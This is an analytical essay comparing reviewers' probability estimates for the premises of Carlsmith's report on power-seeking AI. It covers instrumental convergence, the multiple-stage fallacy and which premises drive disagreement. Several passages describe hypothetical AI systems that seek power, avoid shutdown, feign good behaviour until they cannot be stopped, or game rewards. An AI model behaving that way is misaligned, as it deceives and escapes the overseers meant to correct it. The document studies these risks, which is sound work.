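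Forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they did when these reviews were written, so the low figures for timelines are probably the most outdated part of the reviews, while the arguments about alignment have held up better.

### Whether training would produce power-seeking

In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel accepted one version of instrumental convergence. He wrote that for the vast majority of possible goals, the best plan for a system with a detailed model of the world would include harmful ways of gaining power. But he doubted that much follows from this about the systems people will train, because developers don't pick goals at random.

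He illustrated this with an autonomous toy car that first decides whether to turn its engine on. If it leaves the engine off, it can only sit still. If it turns the engine on, it can follow a huge number of different routes, so the best policy for almost any randomly chosen goal starts the engine. But people who want the engine off can give the car negative feedback whenever it starts, and it will soon learn to stay put. Giving the car finer control over its speed adds many more routes, which makes starting the engine useful for an even larger share of possible goals, but it doesn't make the training any harder.

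He also gives an example against Carlsmith's claim that a planner that misbehaves on some inputs because of faulty objectives will probably also seek power on some inputs. Suppose trainers penalise a system for anything close to violence, and also for using a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The training environment contains many opportunities for violence but only one such door. The system learns to avoid violence in general but only that particular door, so it sometimes walks through fire exits in new buildings. It is misaligned but does not seek power. Carlsmith called this type of example useful. He suggested that objectives about how to act may create less pressure to seek power than objectives about what to achieve, and said he should have distinguished them more clearly.

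Garfinkel acknowledged that lessons from training can fail to carry over to new situations. A system that has learned to avoid exits with green lettering might walk through one with red lettering. But he thought a system consistently penalised for coercion would attempt world conquest only if this kind of failure were extremely large. Many stages lie between a harmless personal assistant and a successful conqueror, including clumsy attempts at conquest, and trainers would notice and penalise them.

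Carlsmith worried most that trainers would unknowingly reward good behaviour that had bad reasoning behind it. For example, a system trained to do science might come to want to learn as much as possible, by any means. It could realise that people would stop it if it used force now, and behave well until they no longer could. Trainers would then see no clumsy attempts to penalise. Carlsmith admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story". He also said he would feel a lot better if he knew that such deception would never occur, so evidence about deception should matter a great deal to both of them.

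Garfinkel agreed that planning makes the danger more plausible, because a system that can plan can rehearse a takeover internally without anyone seeing the early attempts. He compared a system without planning to a Bond villain who has to learn world conquest the way people learn to ride a bicycle, by trying and failing, which someone would notice.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith never agreed on what planning is, even after discussing it further in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Garfinkel thought a planner should be able to improve its decisions by thinking for longer, as the Go program AlphaGo does when it searches through possible moves. Carlsmith required only that something like a simulation of the consequences determine what the system did. Garfinkel had written in his review that the best evidence on whether planning emerges by itself would be whether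 models do dramatically better with more time to think. Developers have since built models that reason at length before answering and do much better as a result. On Garfinkel's own view, that is some reason to raise his 15% estimate.

They also disagreed about what human behaviour shows. Carlsmith saw people's frequent power-seeking as compatible with instrumental convergence. Garfinkel replied that evolution often rewarded violence, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI for murder and might often reward it for letting people switch it off. He recalled that, on high-end estimates of past violence, the average person who passed on their genes may have committed about a quarter of a murder. Even with this history, most people won't consider certain horrifying acts, however useful, and Garfinkel found it easy to imagine training an AI to react the same way.

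Carlsmith called this possibility one of his main sources of optimism, but he was unsure whether the aversion would last as systems became more capable. A system that has learned not to kill people might look for the closest alternative its training didn't rule out, such as freezing them. Developers also can't penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because they want systems to do some of those things, such as learning useful information.

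Garfinkel explained his doubt by comparing plane crashes with exploding trousers. Crashing is a natural way for a plane to fail, and engineers have to work hard to prevent it. Trousers can be made to explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but that is not a natural way for them to fail. He thought it an open question whether a dangerous AI would be more like the plane or the trousers. Carlsmith liked the example and said "things are really looking up" if power-seeking is not a natural failure for capable planners.

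Garfinkel was surprised that his six probabilities multiplied to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. He and Carlsmith were both sympathetic to the idea that splitting the argument into so many steps had biased his answer downwards.

### What instrumental convergence would have to show

When Thorstad reviewed the report, he wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he has since explained in two papers what that argument would have to establish. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) separates three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeed. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many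 of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful but be unwilling to take it from everyone else.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. It shows that, in a certain sense, most reward functions (rules for scoring a system's behaviour) favour keeping options open. Being shut down closes off options, so a system trying to maximise its score will usually avoid it. Thorstad objects that keeping options open falls far short of seizing control of the world. The proof also assumes almost nothing about the system's designers. It shows that any desirable reward function can be rearranged into many undesirable ones, but designers will be trying to choose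 a desirable one. Garfinkel makes the same point without mathematics in his toy car example.

An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions and gives a superintelligent agent preferences about each. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will have no objection to using that region's resources elsewhere, which would be disastrous for anyone living there. But the model doesn't establish whether a real system would be indifferent to the region where humans live, and Thorstad thinks that assumption needs an argument. He also objects that such models often describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't do so.

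Thorstad (2026) addresses the informal argument that misaligned systems will disempower humanity because they are misaligned. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees, and that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would technically be misaligned. A catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it would accept that outcome. The usual examples of training gone wrong are much milder. One agent, rewarded for having no visible dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests.

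Thorstad thinks that more sophisticated systems will make fewer mistakes of this kind. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, since a system with bad goals could give the same answer. Thorstad notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. Tests of what models do when they can act on their own are more relevant.

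Even if all of Thorstad's criticisms are right, they don't justify an estimate of 0.1%. He claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion, and a conclusion can be true even if the arguments for it are bad. To be 99.9% sure that alignment won't be much harder than misalignment, one needs positive reasons to expect it to go well. Garfinkel offered some, and they lowered his estimate only to 15%. Thorstad argues less for his 20% on the incentives premise. He asked for more clarity about agentic planning and how much strategic awareness the argument requires, and the 2024 paper mentions possible objections to the premise without pursuing them. One reader of the published reviews "guffawed" at his total. Another replied that very low probabilities are not wrong in principle, but agreed that some of the numbers were ridiculous.

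Carlsmith has since conceded part of the criticism. He called the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his report, because he argued there that a misaligned system would seek power on some inputs, whereas the alignment premise is about the inputs it will actually receive. Getting from the first claim to the second requires judging how well people can control a system's objectives, abilities and circumstances. He still thinks that how much power someone seeks depends heavily on how easy it is to get. For example, most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but few try to start a billion-dollar company.

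The same idea appears in Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which suggests that classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on AIs being able to take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If takeover is difficult, a system with flawed goals may do better by cooperating. Someone who thinks humans would be hard to overpower therefore has a reason to assign lower probabilities to two of the six premises, disempowerment and alignment difficulty, as Thorstad did.

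### Conceding one premise at a time

The 100% test shows which concession would raise each reviewer's total most. The figures below are new calculations from the reviewers' numbers.

| Reviewer | Product total | Most influential premise | Total with that premise at 100% | Next most influential, with the total it would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 1.7% | Timelines | 17% | Alignment difficulty, 5.7% |
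| Garfinkel | 0.4% | Alignment difficulty | 2.7% | Timelines or disempowerment, 1.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Disempowerment | 2.6% | Timelines, 2.1% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Alignment difficulty | 0.02% | Disempowerment, 0.004% |

Only Wallace could exceed Carlsmith's 5% by conceding a single premise. Garfinkel's total would still be about half of Carlsmith's even if he dropped his main objection entirely, because he was also less worried than Carlsmith about every other premise except incentives. Aschenbrenner's total depends slightly more on disempowerment than on timelines, so his scepticism is only partly about the early premises.

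Thorstad would still put the risk at about 1 in 4,500 if he conceded the premise of alignment difficulty. If he also conceded disempowerment, his total would rise to 4.4%, close to Carlsmith's. Changing one premise at a time probably understates how much his estimate depends on the debate about instrumental convergence. If he became convinced that many AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, he would have reason to raise his numbers for alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment together.

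Wallace's estimate and the superforecasters' are sensitive to different premises. Certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would multiply Wallace's total by ten, but the product of the superforecasters' medians by only 1.25. Certainty about the disempowerment premise would multiply Wallace's total by only 1.33, but the superforecasters' product by 20.

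## High estimates, and the objection that splitting the path lowers the total

Three of Carlsmith's reviewers thought catastrophe far more likely than he did. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his review in September 2022, put the chance at 30%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, put it at 65%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about AI, gave numbers that implied 77%, which he said seemed a bit too low.

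Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) mainly responds to the three-premise version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. Soares gave 85% to timelines, 95% to alignment difficulty and 95% to catastrophe once people deploy misaligned systems. He also gave off-the-cuff numbers for all six premises, which allow a direct comparison.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Soares |
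|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% | 77% | 85% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Product of the early premises | 20.8% | 44% | 52% | 77% |
| Product of the late premises | 24.7% | 68% | 84% | 90% |
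| Product total | 5.1% | 30% | 44% | 69% |
| Stated total | 5% | 30% | 65% | above 77% |

No single premise makes these totals high. If Carlsmith adopted only Kokotajlo's 95% for disempowerment, the change that would matter most, his total would rise to 12%. If Kokotajlo adopted only Carlsmith's 40% for that step, his total would fall to 18%, still more than three times Carlsmith's actual total. A product of probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them, so a pessimist has to defend all six steps as likely, while a sceptic may need a good objection to only one. For example, Kokotajlo's total would fall to 2.3% if he used the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment and kept his other numbers.

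### Why these reviewers expected every step to hold

Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he said he had considered what developers could build with a trillion times as much computing power. He thought there was an 80% chance that this would be enough, because AI had improved steadily with scale and had gained new abilities, such as learning from a few examples. Carlsmith's figure was 65%. They differed more on 2030 in particular, with Kokotajlo at 50% and Carlsmith at 20%.

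Soares pointed out that in 2009 people could easily name things AI couldn't do, such as recognising images or playing Go well. AI had since learned to do most of them, and he thought people now struggled to name new ones that would clearly take decades. Carlsmith was sympathetic but less sure. He noted that neuroscience has progressed impressively for more than fifty years and may still be less than halfway to copying a human brain in software.

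Soares gave a high number for alignment difficulty because he thought the problem only had to be too hard to solve between when one team builds a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one, not uniquely hard. He compared hoping to solve it in that time to a programmer hoping that new code won't have bugs. The premise also requires dangerous systems to look attractive enough to deploy, but Soares expected people under pressure to accept systems that looked bad. In one of his examples, developers catch an AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans stop appearing, which hides the problem without fixing it.

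Carlsmith thought such a discovery would cause much more alarm. He also expected developers to spend years working with gradually more capable systems and learning from them, so that no single deployment would decide the outcome.

They disagreed in the same way about warning shots. Soares called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new and sometimes more dangerous abilities. He argued that if governments can't stop a handful of academics, they won't stop companies with fortunes at stake. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after the much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He could imagine an AI attack that killed 50 million people leading to research bans and threats of war.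 Soares agreed that such an attack might change minds, but thought few systems could do that much harm without also being able to take over completely. Kokotajlo was also pessimistic about how well society would respond, and thought suitable warnings might never come, for many possible reasons.

Someone who expects developers and governments to be reckless will think it more likely that dangerous systems get deployed, that they do great damage and that nobody reins them in afterwards. The high numbers in the table therefore partly reflect a single judgement that raises all three estimates. Carlsmith thought his own numbers were lower because he was more hopeful than Soares about many different things, and that these differences added up.

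The date AI arrives also affects premises other than the first. Soares's three steps leave a 23% chance of avoiding catastrophe by these routes, and 15 of those percentage points come from the chance that the systems won't exist by 2070. He said he would give much better odds if they came after 2070. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) mentions, from memory of a podcast, that Kokotajlo is much less pessimistic about superintelligence arriving after 2030 than before.

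Kokotajlo's AI 2027, released in April 2025, is a scenario in which unchecked development leads to a superintelligence that destroys humanity. In January 2026 he pushed its dates back because he expected AI systems to take longer to code autonomously, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. A delay of a few years hardly affects a premise with a 2070 deadline. But if he thinks later is safer, the delay gives him a reason to lower his probabilities for the premises that follow. Timing would then matter more to his estimate than his 77% for the timelines premise suggests.

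### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo and Soares also believed that Carlsmith's method tends to produce totals that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, named this objection the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. Trump got through the first four. By Silver's numbers, he then had a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

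Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes for the lower total. People judge a late step by how the world looks today, instead of how it would look if all the earlier steps had happened. They forget that an outcome can happen by a route that skips a step. And they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone who wants a small total can get one by listing more steps.

Yudkowsky's example is stronger evidence against Silver's estimates for the later stages than against Silver's total. Yudkowsky granted that a low probability might have been reasonable in 2015. If 2% was right overall and the last two stages should have had a combined probability of 74%, then the first four should have had about 2.7%, less than half the 6% Silver gave them. Silver could have been right about the total but wrong about which stages were doubtful. The same mistake in Carlsmith's argument would make the late premises look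 more important than they are.

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a careless world, high-impact failures and disempowerment each have a 90% chance of happening, and in a careful one each has a 20% chance. Before anything has gone wrong, each looks 55% likely. Multiplying 55% by 55% gives 30%, but the true chance of both is higher:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 42.5%

The first failure is evidence that the world is careless, so the chance of the second should rise from 55% to 77%. Someone who leaves it at 55% has made the first mistake Yudkowsky described. Soares argued that a series of surprises usually has a shared cause of this kind. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested a sudden jump in AI capabilities or general incompetence as possible causes. He added that he had been considering revising his estimate for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars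 of damage might overlap more with worlds where humanity loses power than he had assumed. Such a revision could explain much of the later rise in his total.

The reluctance to give extreme probabilities is easier to test with arithmetic.

| Probability of every step | Total with three steps | Total with six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |

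With six steps, rating each one "very likely" instead of "likely" raises the total from 26% to 74%. Soares observed that someone trying to seem reasonably uncertain would end up near 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three, and that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. He worried that the choice of method had largely determined the answer.

The six probabilities in Kokotajlo's review multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%, and he has said that his real view is more pessimistic than the product for reasons related to this fallacy. Raising any one of the six to 100% would not close the gap, since even certainty about alignment difficulty would bring the product only to 58%. Small increases to all six would close it, because their geometric mean is 87% and a mean of 93% would give 65%. Few people can tell 87% from 93% when they imagine a world that has already passed several of these steps.

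But the fallacy can't explain most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Carlsmith, because they used the same six premises and got 44% and 5%. If Carlsmith had set every premise ten percentage points too low, correcting them (with a cap of 100%) would raise his total to about 13%. That is a large change, but 13% is still much closer to 5% than to 44%.

A preference for middling numbers also doesn't explain why the superforecasters' total was so low. Their 5% for disempowerment is far from the middle, so a reluctance to give extreme answers would have pushed it up. They may still have failed to imagine the earlier premises coming true. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* quotes the survey question about multiplying, which came after the superforecasters had given their numbers. It's therefore hard to learn much from the 13 who stated totals close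 to their own products, since they may have seen no bias or may simply have multiplied.

### Three steps instead of six

Carlsmith added the three-premise version, which drops incentives and treats the late premises as one step, partly to test for this bias. If he gave middling answers regardless of the question, halving the number of steps should have raised his total to about 23%, based on his old average of 61% per step. Instead, he gave lower probabilities per step, and his total was again about 5%.

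This is some evidence that his total reflects what he believed, but it isn't an independent test, because he had already worked out the six-step answer and warned that he was used to thinking in those terms. A better test would give the short version to people who had never seen the six-step one.

Soares completed the short version first and then the long one, as in the table above. His total fell from 77% to 69%, as the fallacy would lead us to expect, but the drop was modest because he gave two premises 100%. A commenter under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argued that people shouldn't hesitate to do that, since giving a step 100% is no bolder than leaving it off the list. Anyone could add steps such as "and the laws of physics haven't destroyed the universe yet". Ten such steps at a cautious 99% each would cut a total by about a tenth for no good reason.

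Shortening the list of premises changes which one appears to matter most, even when the total probability stays the same. These figures come from applying the 100% test to both versions of Carlsmith's argument.

| Step set to 100% | Total, six-premise version | Total, three-premise version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Timelines | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 12.8% | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 12.8% | not a separate step |
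| All late premises as one step | 20.8% | 22.8% |

In the long version, alignment difficulty and disempowerment tie for the largest effect. In the short version, what happens after misalignment is clearly the most influential step, although Carlsmith's beliefs have barely changed. The long version had divided that step into three, which spread the doubt about it across them. Someone could split alignment difficulty the same way, by asking separately whether training produces bad goals, whether tests miss them and whether the systems still look worth using. Each part would then seem less important than the whole does now.

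The 100% test overstates how much the estimate would rise if the incentives premise turned out to be unnecessary. Setting the premise to 100% in the long version raises the product of the early premises from 20.8% to 26%. Dropping the requirement raises it only to 22.8%, because Carlsmith thinks dangerous systems are much less likely to look worth deploying where incentives are weak. By his numbers, then, the possibility of skipping the incentives step seems to add little risk.

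Pessimists give more weight to routes to catastrophe outside the six premises. Lifland put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%, five to ten points above his total for the six premises. Soares thought people might deploy a dangerous system by accident even if it didn't look attractive. Carlsmith accepted that such routes exist but doubted that they account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI, since nearly every such catastrophe would involve capable systems, a trillion dollars of damage and humanity losing power.

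### Asking what has to go right

Carlsmith's appendix also restates the argument in terms of survival: humanity is fine if APS systems don't become feasible, or if they do but there are no strong incentives to build them, and so on. Soares objected that this changes the wording but not the structure, because survival still needs only one step to fail. Assigning 50% to each of the six steps gives survival a chance of 63 in 64.

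Soares offered a list in which survival requires every condition to hold. Humanity would need at least twenty years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted people to make one list for survival and another for catastrophe, then explain why the answers differ.

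The two kinds of list can give very different totals. A person who answers 50% to every question gets a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six premises and an 87.5% chance from Soares's three. Timing also affects the totals differently. Any arrival before 2070, early or late, satisfies Carlsmith's first premise. In Soares's list, having twenty years to prepare has the lowest probability of the three conditions, and raising it to 100% would double the chance of survival to 45%.

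Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three things. It might survive with less than twenty years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Soares's list leaves out these routes to survival. This is the reverse of the second mistake Yudkowsky describes, where a list of steps to disaster can leave out other routes to disaster.

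Lifland's proposal starts from board games, where good players often think about win conditions, or positions from which they are confident of winning. He thought forecasters should ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is, and stays, extremely unlikely. One candidate was an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with safer AI systems monitoring for dangerous ones while researchers work on alignment.

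His main reason was the number of people who might build these systems. Safety requires that nobody deploys a system that takes over, but someone who works through Carlsmith's premises tends to picture one system and ask whether it would. If twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 64%, but a forecaster who pictures one of them will think disaster unlikely. Asking what has to go right makes the combined risk easier to see, and it would mainly raise the estimates for high-impact failures and disempowerment.

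Carlsmith agreed that a state in which no one deploys such systems is important, and that his report could have said so more clearly. But he thought a broader search for good outcomes would bring in too many other dangers, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. Lifland accepted that some of those dangers were outside the report's scope, but still wanted forecasters to ask which situations would be stable. The proposal is convincing on that narrower point, because a world can get through its first trillion-dollar failure and still be at risk of another if one developer is careless.

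### When the steps are really there

Some events do need many things to happen, as in Carlsmith's example of a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying the probabilities is not a fallacy there. He thought arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", the number of separate conditions they really depend on, and that finding it takes judgement. If one underlying cause makes several steps likely, that cause should become a step of its own. He thought the case for AI catastrophe needs at least three steps: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to deal with it.

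A single direct estimate avoids the multiplication but still depends on these conditions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several such estimates, including 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess". A reader can't tell from these numbers whether Yampolskiy and Hinton disagree about alignment, how governments would respond, or something else.

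The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, also broke questions into steps all the time, according to a participant quoted in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. Other commenters fairly objected to the word "fallacy", because it lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is too low should be able to say what he overlooked.

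Long lists can also mislead in the other direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how listing many ways for something to happen can make it look too likely. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each give a total probability of 65%. If the correct figure for each was 3%, the total should have been 26%, but a reader who checked the routes one at a time might not have objected to any of the 10% figures.

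One remedy is to remove steps that are nearly certain. The programmer Jeff Kaufman did this with his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky had singled out that estimate as an especially bad case of the fallacy, although Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. In Carlsmith's argument, this remedy would remove the catastrophe premise for Soares, who gave it 100%, and probably for Carlsmith, but not for the superforecasters, whose median was 40%.

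## Which premises separate the estimators most

Carlsmith differs from individual critics over different premises. Disempowerment accounts for most of the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters', timelines account for the gap with Wallace's, and alignment difficulty accounts for the largest part of the gap with Garfinkel's. Finding the premises that matter most across the whole group requires comparing every pair of estimators.

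Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments, including Soares, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Wallace, Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Thorstad. Of the other five, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wanted more attention to the biases of people who decide whether to deploy AI. The philosopher Ben Levinstein asked about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and about people voluntarily handing over power. Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, was somewhat more hopeful than Carlsmith about avoiding high-impact failures. Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, expected warning shots to prevent most large failures. Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, thought the argument neglected the links between people misusing AI and AI going wrong by itself.

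| Estimator | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product of early premises | Product of late premises | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 77% | 90% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 52% | 84% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 44% | 68% | 30% |
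| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 32% | 36% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 23% | 40% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 20.8% | 24.7% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 22% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 36% | 6.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2.4% | 71% | 2% |
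| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 8% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 3.6% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | 50% | none given | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | unknown | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.015% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |

The products are new calculations. Wallace's late product again uses 100% for the catastrophe premise. Anonymous 2's answers are hard to interpret. The reviewer may have intended the timelines figure as "above 0.99%", and gave such a low figure for catastrophe that they may have misread the premise.

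Anonymous 1 and Wallace both stated a total of 2% but agreed on little else. Anonymous 1 thought APS systems almost certain by 2070 and expected people to stop them from doing much damage. Wallace thought such systems unlikely by then but expected a disaster if they came. Tarsney and Carlsmith are close on the early premises as a group. Tarsney's lower numbers for high-impact failures and catastrophe would by themselves make his total about half of Carlsmith's, but his slightly higher number for disempowerment narrows the gap.

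### Dividing the spread among the premises

The log contribution divides the gap between two people's totals among the six premises. Extending it to a group requires variance and covariance. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out they are. The covariance of two sets is the average, across people, of the difference from the mean in the first set multiplied by the difference from the mean in the second. It is positive when people who are high on the first tend to be high on the second.

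Write x1 to x6 for the logarithms of one person's six probabilities, and L for their sum, which is the logarithm of that person's product total. The share of premise k in the group's spread is then:

share of premise k = Cov(xk, L) ÷ Var(L)

The six covariances add up to the variance of L, so the shares add up to 100%. A premise gets a large share if people differ widely on it and those differences correlate with their totals. It gets a small share if everybody gives similar numbers for it, or if people who are optimistic about it are pessimistic about the other premises.

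Comparing the estimators in pairs gives the same shares. Each premise's share is the average fraction of the gap between two estimators that it accounts for, taken over all pairs and weighted by the square of the log gap. The hundredfold gap between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel therefore counts about 150 times as much as the gap between Carlsmith and Tarsney, whose numbers multiply to 5.1% and 3.5%.

The calculation can directly use the estimates of Carlsmith and the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave all six probabilities in their reviews. These nine people exclude Wallace and Anonymous 2, who each left one probability blank, and Soares, who gave his six numbers off the cuff. The working for disempowerment, using natural logarithms, is below.

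| Estimator | Log of disempowerment, minus the group's mean | Log of product total, minus the group's mean | The two multiplied | Second column squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 0.61 | 2.22 | 1.35 | 4.94 |
| Lifland | 0.44 | 1.85 | 0.81 | 3.42 |
| Levinstein | −0.03 | 0.88 | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| Nanda | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Carlsmith | −0.26 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tarsney | −0.03 | −0.29 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
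| Anonymous 1 | 0.55 | −0.73 | −0.41 | 0.54 |
| Aschenbrenner | −0.95 | −2.21 | 2.09 | 4.86 |
| Garfinkel | −0.54 | −2.46 | 1.34 | 6.03 |
| Sum, before rounding | 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 21.08 |

Garfinkel's 30% for disempowerment has a logarithm of −1.20, which is 0.54 below the group's mean of −0.66. The logarithm of his total is −5.51, which is 2.46 below the mean of −3.05. Multiplying the two distances gives 1.34. These products add up to 5.28 across the nine people, and dividing that by 21.08, the corresponding sum for the totals, gives disempowerment's share of 25%. Anonymous 1 lowers the share because their number for disempowerment is high but their total is below average.

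Repeating this for every premise, and then for slightly different groups, gives these shares.

| Premise | The nine | Nine plus Thorstad | Nine plus Wallace | Nine without Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 20% | 1% | 27% | 18% |
| 2. Incentives | 2% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 25% | 47% | 26% | 13% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 17% | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 25% | 36% | 22% | 26% |
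| 6. Catastrophe | 11% | under 1% | 10% | 14% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment separate the nine estimators most, and equally, but no single premise dominates. The late premises together account for 53% of the spread, slightly more than the early ones. Incentives account for almost none of it, because estimates for that premise range only from 50% to 90% and the two lowest come from Nanda and Anonymous 1, whose overall probabilities of catastrophe are near the middle.

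The timelines premise accounts for 20% of the disagreement, mostly because of Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, the only two of the nine estimators who give it a probability below 50%. Adding Wallace, with his catastrophe premise set to 100%, makes timelines the largest source of disagreement.

Thorstad's effect is much larger. His total is about 18,000 times smaller than the next lowest, and he would account for 78% of the variance in a group of ten. The shares would then mostly reflect how he differs from everyone else on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. This is a weakness of using logarithms with very small probabilities. It's a good reason to leave him out of the main calculation, but not a reason to think he is wrong.

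Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel account for three-quarters of the variance among the nine estimators. Removing Garfinkel alone halves alignment difficulty's share of that variance. Removing Aschenbrenner lowers disempowerment's share from 25% to 19%, and removing Anonymous 1 lowers the share for high-impact failures from 17% to 11%. Adding Soares changes no share by more than three percentage points. The ranking of the top few premises therefore depends heavily on who is included, but the low share for incentives is fairly robust.

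On a logarithmic scale, the gap between Aschenbrenner's 0.5% and Carlsmith's 5% is slightly larger than the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Kokotajlo's 44%. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe would probably care more about the second gap.

Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so these people are not a random sample, and most of those who agreed already had an interest in the subject. They also answered at different times. Aschenbrenner replied in August 2021, while Levinstein's review was added to the published set in July 2023, after ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations. Some of the apparent disagreement about timelines may just reflect when each person wrote.

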